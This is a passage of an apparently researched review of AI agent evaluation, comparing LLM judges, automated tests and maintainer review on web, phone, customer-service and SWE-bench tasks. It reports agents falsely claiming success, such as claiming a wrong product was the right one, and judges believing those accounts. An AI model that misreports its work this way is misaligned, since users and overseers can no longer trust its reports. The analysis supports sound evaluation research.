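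| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o's success rate nine points above Qwen2.5-VL's. The judge reversed this order because it overstated Qwen's rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 8. The check also reversed it, because it understated GPT-4o's rate by 17 points and Qwen's by 4. Schultzberg describes this kind of unequal accuracy with hypothetical numbers. With two more benchmarks included, the judge overstated success in 9 of 11 cases and the check understated it in all 11.

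Many of the false passes resulted from something the agent wrote. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase.

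Lù and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge runs from the agent's actions and reasoning, without the final web page. Its precision was 60.7%, compared with 61.5% to 64.5% when it saw the page as a screenshot, as text or as both. This small difference suggests that the judge relied mostly on the agent's account. When the same model flagged a run for unwanted side effects, such as extra purchases, it was right only about 7% of the time.

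### Phone tasks

Those judges ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges that ran on somewhat newer models. They used 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones, covering 289 tasks from six benchmarks. Two to four graduate students labelled each run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. About 53% of the runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would be right about 53% of the time.

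Crossing six judging methods with five language models gave 30 judges, with the following accuracy.

| Method and what the judge sees | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini | GLM-4.6V | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidArena: actions and screen text | 87.7% | 88.2% | 83.9% | 84.6% | 79.0% |
| A3, final state: last screen only | 83.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 78.4% |
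| A3, essential states: subgoals one by one | 83.7% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| SPA-Bench: all screenshots, with taps marked | 89.8% | 90.6% | 82.2% | 80.1% | 84.7% |
| AgentRewardBench: last screen and a summary of steps | 89.3% | 82.8% | 86.1% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| Simple baseline: actions and up to 48 screenshots | 90.9% | 90.8% | 84.9% | 85.7% | 86.0% |

No other method, however elaborate, was significantly better than the baseline, a short prompt with screenshots sampled evenly from the run. With GPT-5 mini, the baseline used about a sixth as many tokens as the SPA-Bench method. Giving it only the last screenshot lowered its score by 2.4 to 7.0 points. A small judge that other researchers had trained specifically on web runs scored 76.3%, below all 30. The baseline's stated confidence did not help to find its mistakes, because it reported high confidence in at least 95% of its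 verdicts with every model.

A team usually has to choose a judge before it has labels for its own tasks. To simulate this, Wang, Gu and colleagues picked the most accurate of the 30 judges on five of the benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each benchmark held out. The chosen judge ranked between first and ninth on the held-out benchmark and was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge, with a largest gap of 4.5 points. The choice of judge therefore carried over fairly well to new tasks, at least with the same four agents. The chosen judge's accuracy carried over less well, ranging from 85.7% on one held-out benchmark to 94.9% on another, so a team still needs its own labels to correct the score.

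The most accurate judge also ranked agents well, with a rank correlation of 0.97 against the human labels. This somewhat overstates its ability, because the 24 "agents" are combinations of a model and a benchmark with true success rates from 14% to 89%, so most pairs are easy to order. Across the 30 judges, how well a judge ranked agents had no correlation with its precision but a correlation of 0.90 with its F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and is high only if both are. With GPT-5 mini, for instance, the A3 method that checks subgoals had a precision of 92.3% but missed over a third of the successes, and its estimates of success rates were off by 16 points on average.

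To find out why judges fail, Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five older methods got wrong. GPT-5 mini and Qwen2.5-VL tended to err in opposite directions. With GPT-5 mini, there were 48 such runs, and the judges had rejected a real success in 30 of them. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78, and the judges had accepted a failure in 71.

The most common cause of GPT-5 mini's false rejections was giving too much weight to the last screen (12 of the 30 runs). In one, the agent created a folder as requested and then moved to another screen, and the judges concluded that the folder didn't exist. In nine more, the judges required more than the task did, such as a sent message when the user had only asked to start a chat. In seven, no screenshot showed the change, as when an agent added songs to a queue through a menu without the queue ever being captured. Qwen's false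 passes came from overlooking a condition in the task (27 runs), accepting partial work (27) or accepting a screen that only looked right (17). One agent was asked for the nearest car park but opened an arbitrary one from the search results, and the judges didn't check the distances. Another agent typed a note but never saved it. More screenshots can help in cases like the folder, but the reliable way to catch the unsaved note is to look for the file on the phone.

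### Runs in which the agent wrongly reports success

The unsaved note is an example of what Advani (2026) calls false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, in which the agent says it has finished but the state of the system shows otherwise. Advani studied it on tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which agents change bookings, orders and phone accounts. The benchmark determines true success by comparing the final state with the correct one, so what the agent says doesn't affect the result.

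Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the agent's last message, using text patterns that agreed with a human reader on 91.5% of 200 runs. In 616 failures the agent falsely claimed success, in 753 it admitted failure or handed the customer to a human, and 361 were unclear. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking. They made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result. Only telecom gives the customer this ability, so other differences between the domains may explain the gap.

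Advani gave five judge models a sample of about 300 runs, varying the information and instructions in the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest AUC for telling false successes from true ones, 0.64, when the agent's last message was removed. It scored 0.58 with the full transcript, and a checklist of things to verify made no difference. Even with the benchmark's own task specification, which the agent was never given, it reached only 0.63. GPT-4o stayed close to chance, between 0.46 and 0.55.

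When false successes were compared with admitted failures on tau2-bench, the AUC was between 0.18 and 0.30 for every judge and prompt. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task, and in both groups it had not, so a perfect judge would score the groups alike and get an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. An AUC of 0.2 means that in about four pairs out of five, the judge rated the false success as more complete than the admitted failure. The judges separated the groups quite well because they believed the agent's own account of whether it had succeeded.

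For the same reason, Advani's second experiment provides little evidence of how well judges recognise success. It used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it stops. The judges saw only the agent's sequence of calls to the apps and, in some cases, the task or a checklist. Their AUCs ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. But all 200 runs in the sample had failed, so a perfect judge would again have scored 0.5.

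Simple text classifiers did better than the judges. After training on labelled runs, a classifier based on word frequencies separated false from true successes on new tau2-bench tasks with an AUC of 0.83. It depended on the vocabulary of its domain, and its AUC fell to about 0.67 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks. Advani also reports that reviewing the 10% of runs with the most suspicious scores would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. These two percentages are not comparable, because the reported precision implies that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge can catch only 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs.

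### How agreement with people can reach 97%

Other studies report that AI judges agree with people almost perfectly. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on incomplete requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent has to infer the restaurant from the user's history and ask about the time and party size. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with human annotators about task success on 97.0% of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.94. The 95% interval for agreement is roughly 92% to 99%, still far above what would be expected from an AUC of 0.64.

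The studies' results differ in large part because they compare different runs. Advani compared false successes with true ones, and nearly all of these runs end with a confident claim. An ordinary sample also contains agents that give up, get stuck or say they have failed, and a judge is scored as correct for failing each of those runs. Suppose a judge passed every true and false success on tau2-bench and correctly failed all the other runs. It would detect no false successes, but it would be right on 94% of the 9,876 runs, with a kappa of 0.75.

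The same effect appears in the AUC. The AUC over all failures is the average of the AUCs for each type of failure, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose a judge has an AUC of 0.64 against false successes and 0.95 against all other failures. Its overall AUC is 0.94 if false successes are 3% of failures, as in the telecom tasks, and about 0.80 if they are half. Bodhwani and colleagues' best judge of customer-service conversations, which saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, reached an AUC of 0.73 over all failures.

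The judge in *iPrefBench* also had an answer key, which listed the criteria for each task and the values the simulated user had in mind. A common failure on this benchmark is that the agent accepts the travel dates the app has filled in without considering them. With the key, the judge can catch this by comparing two dates, but without it the booking would look fine. The key also helps the judge agree with the annotators on whole runs. The judge matched them on 95.7% of individual criteria, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of its criteria, about five on average. Most runs fail, often on several criteria, in which case one wrong mark doesn't change the verdict.

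An answer key can't explain the whole gap, because giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 one on tau2-bench hardly helped. Ning and colleagues used a newer model, showed it screenshots and had it mark one criterion at a time. Any of these might account for the rest of the gap.

The way a judge receives the evidence can greatly affect how often it agrees with people. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that judges agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time when they judged runs directly from screenshots. When the judges first wrote out what each screenshot showed and then based their verdict on that list, agreement on the same runs rose to between 89% and 97%. The main judge reached 91.3% on 126 runs.

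*EVIDENT* also shows how a person and a judge can agree and both be wrong. One agent had to report what the medical site WebMD says about burnout. It answered confidently, but the only page it had reached was a list of loosely related search results that didn't contain the statement. Nam and colleagues define task success by the question and the final answer alone, so a plausible invented answer can count as a success. Their judges and annotators nearly always agreed on task success. They disagreed mostly about whether the agent had seen the evidence it needed and whether that evidence supported its claims.

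It therefore matters whether the human labeller saw the real final state.

| Study | What determined the true outcome | Result for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Experts with the run's record and access to the website | Precision of 70% at best |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Annotators with screenshots, actions and reasoning | Accuracy of 76% to 91% |
| Ning and colleagues | Annotators who marked each criterion | 97.0% agreement |
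| Nam and colleagues | Annotators who labelled the answer and its evidence | 91.3% agreement |
| Advani | Final state of the simulated system | AUC of 0.64 at best, false against true successes |

The phone study allows a direct comparison of human labels with the state of the device because one of its benchmarks, AndroidWorld, has programs that inspect the phone after a run. The annotators marked 78 of the 205 AndroidWorld runs as successes, but the programs marked about ten of those as failures. Perhaps some of the programs were too strict, or the annotators missed something that no screenshot showed, such as an unsaved file. A judge that matched the annotators perfectly would differ from the programs' results on those runs.

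Readers should also check whose ratings an agreement figure compares. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.9% agreement between two human experts who rated the quality of the tasks and scoring criteria from 1 to 5, counting any two ratings within one point as agreement. This figure is not evidence about the AI judge that applies those criteria to agents.

### What a process score adds

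A process score can look informative simply because it repeats what the evaluator already knows. If every run that crashed gets a low process score, the score will correlate with success, but the crash log already contained that information. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for the improvement that a new measure brings to a prediction made from existing ones. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, the existing measures are the visible result of a run and its cost in time and tokens:

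incremental value = AUC(visible result, cost and process score) − AUC(visible result and cost)

Both AUCs measure how well a statistical model predicts a later outcome. Each prediction is for a code repository left out of the model's training data, so that memorising does not raise the AUC.

The agents' task was to write a regression test, a small program that fails while a certain bug is present and passes once the bug is fixed. Three agents of different sizes produced 1,255 runs on 158 bugs from seven Python projects. Each agent could try its test on the faulty code but never saw the fix. The visible result was whether the submitted test ran on the faulty code and failed there. The hidden outcome, which neither agent nor judge could see, required the test to pass with the real fix in place, pass again on a repeat, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Of the 1,255 runs,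 722 produced a test that ran and failed on the faulty code, but only 208 of those met the hidden standard. Most of the other 514 tests failed for reasons unrelated to the bug.

The judges were all Qwen3 models, named here by their number of parameters in billions (B). They rated each run on five aspects of the work, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug. The process score is the average of those five ratings.

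| Judge | AUC of process score alone | Incremental value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.642 | +0.014 (−0.011 to +0.050) |
| 8B | 0.676 | +0.020 (−0.014 to +0.060) |
| 14B | 0.665 | +0.023 (−0.006 to +0.065) |
| 14B, reasoning before it scores | 0.700 | +0.018 (−0.012 to +0.057) |
| 32B | 0.728 | +0.050 (+0.013 to +0.095) |

The 32B judge raised the AUC from 0.826 to 0.876. The smaller judges added no detectable improvement, although their intervals do not rule out a modest one. In a direct comparison on the same runs, the 32B judge added more than each of the smaller judges. Judges from Google's Gemma family showed a similar pattern, with a 27B model raising the AUC by 0.049 and a 12B model raising it by 0.003.

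The 32B judge's average gain combines very different results across agents. The judge added 0.110 on runs by the smallest agent but only 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero, on runs by the largest. It had more to add for the smallest agent because the visible result and cost predicted that agent's hidden outcome poorly. The evidence is narrow, because two of the seven projects supplied 91% of the tests that met the hidden standard.

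The paper concludes that simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, recover most of what the judge adds, but its own figures make this doubtful. Adding eight such counts to the existing measures, the visible result and cost, reduced the judge's incremental value from 0.050 to 0.020. Yet the counts alone raised the AUC of those measures only from 0.826 to 0.827. The judge's contribution shrank because the model with both the judge and the counts reached only 0.847, compared with 0.876 for the model with the judge but no counts. That looks more like overfitting, where extra variables fit chance patterns in some repositories and make the model's predictions worse on others, than like counts replacing the judge.

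Showing the judge the visible result can make a process score look better than it is. When the researchers gave the 32B judge this result, the AUC of its score alone rose by 0.103 to 0.831, but the score's incremental value rose only from 0.050 to 0.056. The judge had mostly incorporated the visible result into its score, which doesn't help an evaluator who already has that result. Showing the judge the correct fix made no detectable difference, and neither did hiding all tool output and leaving only the agent's actions and words. Like the web judges, the 32B judge could reach much the same verdict from the agent's account, although the 14B judge got worse without the tool output.

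### Tests of stronger judges

All the judges in that experiment are open models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026. *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on the related task of judging individual steps taken by agents that use a desktop computer. It did not measure incremental validity, so it remains unknown whether a stronger judge would add more than 0.050.

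The benchmark has 305 tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals that an agent must complete in order. For every step, trained annotators recorded which subgoal it aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer independently labelled the same steps, which gives a human standard for comparison. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" labels so that the rarer label counts equally. The AI judge is GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models tested, at its highest reasoning setting.

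| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it aim at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising completed subgoals, but much worse at questions about process. People also found the process questions harder, but the difference was much smaller. The judge rarely recognised that a subgoal was impossible, for instance because a required menu option did not exist. It labelled 5.1% of cases infeasible, compared with 15.3% for the annotators. With reasoning switched off, it did slightly better, labelling 9.7% infeasible.

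Cost is not a major obstacle to using AI judges. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 80 cents per run and agreed with the annotators on 94.1% of subgoals when judging whether each was eventually completed, compared with 95.6% for the human reviewer. The smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed on 91.2% and cost 5 cents per run.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite the 94.1% to justify using GPT-5.6 Sol to score 14 agents by the share of tasks in which they complete every feasible subgoal. Whole tasks are harder to judge correctly than single subgoals, because a task has about nine subgoals and, if errors were independent, 43% of tasks would contain at least one. The share of tasks judged wrongly should be lower, since errors probably cluster in difficult runs and many would not change the result for the task. But the top six agents score between 74.4% and 77.7%, and with 305 tasks the sampling error alone is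 nearly five points either way. The judge's scores therefore can't show which of the six is best, though they do separate these agents from the weakest ones, which score below 20%.

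## Expert review of work that passed automated tests

Coding benchmarks score an agent's work by running the code, so the agent's confident account of that work can't affect the result. This avoids one of the main weaknesses of AI judges. But tests detect only the faults their writers thought of, and experts who read the changes that passed have found many others.

### How SWE-bench grades a change

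Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. It never sees the tests that its change has to pass.

SWE-bench grades each task with tests that developers wrote to check one particular fix. An incomplete change can therefore pass if no test covers the missing part, and a correct change can fail if it differs from the original fix in a detail that a test relies on. In 2024, OpenAI had experts screen 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and the 500 that they kept became SWE-bench Verified.

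### METR's first comparison

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with a full reading of the code on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks came from METR's trial of AI tools with experienced developers, who had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, one per task, and found none ready to merge.

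| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, passing changes had nearly as many faults as failing ones, but there were only four passing changes, so a single fault moves a figure by 25 percentage points. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developer spent on the whole task. These time estimates were rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and tests.

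### Review by maintainers

In METR's larger study of March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The tests had passed 265 of them and failed 31.

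The maintainers either accepted a change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR made the review easier for the agents by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault its staff had found in every passing change in 2025. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests.

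METR did not tell its reviewers who or what had written each change. This matters because some maintainers reject AI-written code on sight. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) found that maintainers' reasons for flagging changes as low-quality AI output ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". METR concedes that its reviewers may have recognised AI-written code by its style, so the blinding was probably imperfect.

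The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 human changes in the sample, and most of their objections to the rest were small. On average, they rated a human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way there. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

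Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Since the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, the maintainers must have accepted roughly 40% of the passing changes, compared with nearly 70% of the human changes. The tests' precision was therefore about 40%, or a little under 60% after the adjustment.

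Dividing by 0.68 amounts to a Rogan–Gladen correction with sensitivity 0.68 and specificity 1, which assumes that maintainers mistakenly reject about a third of good changes but never accept a bad one. If they also accepted one bad change in ten, the corrected precision would fall to about one half. The 68% baseline is also uncertain, because a sample of 47 has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals leave out. Baselines at the two ends of that range would give adjusted gaps of roughly 17 and 30 points, both of which are large.

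Maintainers' objections to minor details also don't fully explain the gap. The unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points when METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

### Reasons for rejection

Some rejected changes did not resolve the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that did not do what the issue asked. Acceptance hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

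Someone who needs a quick fix to a private script may not care about house style. For that person, the tests are a better proxy for success than METR's headline figure suggests.

The headline figure also assumes that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 issues, and found a wrongly failed change for only one issue. This supports the assumption, but the sample was small and METR did not pick it at random. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

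### Whether the gap is growing

METR estimates that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate. If the estimate is reliable, benchmark scores would overstate how fast agents are improving as well as how capable they are. METR calls the evidence weak, and its own breakdown supports that assessment.

| Data | Adjusted gap (points) | Growth of the gap per year (standard error) |
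|---|---|---|
| All projects and models | 24.2 | +9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 | +4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 | +23.7 (10.5) |

Every row has a gap, but the one in scikit-learn seems to be shrinking. The blog Entropic Thoughts refitted METR's acceptance rates and found that a flat line predicted them slightly better than a gentle upward slope. It concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to establish either that conclusion or METR's slope. A constant acceptance rate can also hide progress from broken code to code that only needs tidying.

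METR does not claim that benchmarks are uninformative or that agents cannot write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the first review. Better instructions might remove many of the quality problems. The issues were also old, and maintainers' standards may shift as agents write more of the code. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

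### What happens after a merge

A maintainer's acceptance is also an imperfect measure of success. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents claimed would make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the claimed improvement when the researchers measured it, and nine gave no significant gain or slowed the program. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown the maintainer that anything had improved.

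Merged work may also need repair later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that someone later had to fix a change were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. Maintainers may overlook more faults in agents' changes than in human ones, in which case comparing acceptance rates would make agents' work look better than it is. The difference may also arise because agents take on different kinds of work.

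### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on good changes that fail the tests, whereas METR looked mainly at bad changes that pass. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never gave. In one task, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original developers chose, so they crash if a working solution uses any other name. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered functionality that the description didn't mention. The original fix for one task in the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, and the tests check all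 three, but the description given to the agent mentions only one.

These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 tasks outside the audit have none. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so it was bound to find mostly tests that are too strict. The audit was unlikely to detect tasks with lax tests, because o3 would usually pass them.

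These results are compatible with METR's one in 27, because a change can fail an unfair test and still be unfit to merge. OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a working solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge a particular change that had failed the tests.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that is not in the task description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of original fixes. Unfair tests lower scores most for models that have not memorised the solutions, so they can also distort comparisons between models.

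OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited that benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

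| Fault | Consequence | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | Correct solutions fail over unstated details | Too low |
| Description incomplete | Solutions fail for missing a requirement nobody could infer | Too low |
| Description misleading | Agents that follow it fail | Too low |
| Tests cover too little | Incomplete solutions pass | Too high |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description that specifies one space when the hidden test requires two.

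The engineers and the AI-assisted review disagreed most about tests that cover too little. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. Apart from those tasks, both reviews found faults in roughly a quarter of the benchmark, and most of these faults cause correct work to fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, similarly judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. If 24% are unsolvable, a model that solved all the others would score 76%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it would have to have passed some of the unsolvable tasks, perhaps by guessing or remembering the hidden requirement.

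Both of OpenAI's reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so their rough agreement is not evidence about the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, where lax tests may be more common.

Audits like these depend on someone's opinion of what counts as a fair test. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reduces that dependence in an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents. Two AI models look for faults, but a suspected fault counts only if running code confirms it. For example, to show that a test is too strict, the models must produce an alternative fix that the test rejects. They still have to judge whether that alternative is reasonable. Repairing the tasks was harder than finding the faults, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit.

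### Stronger tests

Researchers can write better tests and rerun the old changes against them instead of asking people to read each change. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) did this for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A language model first wrote more tests for each task, including tests for lines of code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote deliberately flawed versions of the original fix that still passed the project's own tests. Whenever a flawed version also passed the new tests, the model wrote another test to catch it. If a harmless variation of the fix failed, the model relaxed the test responsible.

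The 30 leading agents produced 11,041 changes that passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests, and the agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average. Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected changes and judged that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete. Scores fell by 16.5 points on average on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, so the harder tasks there did not have better tests.

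New tests can be unfair in the same way as old ones. The researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the new tests required some peculiarity of the original fix. They corrected those tests, but leaving the 53 tasks out instead lowers the share of rejected changes to 15%. Some of the remaining rejections are also open to argument. In one Django task, which asks for a new way to pass a database password to another program, 25 changes failed because they did not convert the password to text first, as the original fix does. A numeric password would break them, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so OpenAI's auditors might have called handling them an unstated requirement.

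Other studies used different standards and got very different results. *UTBoost* (2025), which had earlier used a language model to add tests, strengthened only ten of the 500 tasks in Yu and colleagues' comparison. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three agents in which a flaw in SWE-bench's procedure had let incorrect changes pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated tests to find any difference in behaviour between a passing change and the original fix, but such a difference is not necessarily an error.

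| Standard applied to changes that had passed | Share that fell short |
|---|---|
| Tests added by *UTBoost* | 1% |
| Corrected SWE-bench procedure | 7.8% |
| Tests added by Yu and colleagues | 15% to 20% |
| Same behaviour as the original fix | 29.6% |
| Maintainers' approval, adjusted for their strictness | about 43% |
| Maintainers' approval, unadjusted | about 62% |

The agents differ from row to row, but most of the spread in results probably comes from differences in the standard applied. Maintainers object to many things that no test of behaviour can detect, so stronger tests could close only part of the gap METR found.

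### Newer models

As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter studies, contains no repeat of the maintainer review. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks created by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what a change must do before they would merge it. Tests check some of these criteria and an AI judge checks others. A change that misses any essential criterion scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the points.

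Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the June 2026 launch, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. One of its failures shows how the criteria go beyond tests. The task was to send every warning in a program through a new function. For multi-line warnings, the model used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new destination.

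These scores suggest that the models of mid-2026 still struggled to write mergeable code, at least on tasks chosen for difficulty. Unlike in METR's experiment, no maintainer reviewed the models' changes as they came in, and Lu and colleagues do not report how often the benchmark's results match a maintainer's decision on the same change. FrontierCode is therefore still a proxy, though its designers aimed to measure the right outcome.

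### Errors in levels and errors in rankings

METR's 24-point gap is an error in the level of the scores, and it affects the ranking only if its size varies between agents. Yu and colleagues' results for the five agents that led the original ranking give an idea of how much such errors vary.

| Agent | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Fall (points) | Rank among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
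| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 16.6 | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 12.0 | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 15.6 | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 13.0 | 4th to 3rd |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 14.6 | 5th to 6th |

The five agents' original scores lie within 2.4 points of one another, but the drops in their scores differ by up to 4.6 points, so their original order means little. Across all 30 agents, the old and new rankings have a correlation of 0.82, so the broad order held. All 30 changed places, but even small drops in scores can cause many such changes. *UTBoost*'s few extra tests lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average, and 24 agents still changed places because so many were nearly tied.

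METR's data contain a larger reversal. METR converted its results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
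| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results but ties for last by maintainer reviews, which fits the maintainers' low opinion of its code quality. The time horizons for individual models are unreliable because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length and METR had to extrapolate. Still, a team that chose GPT-5 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet for its test results might have got fewer changes it could merge.

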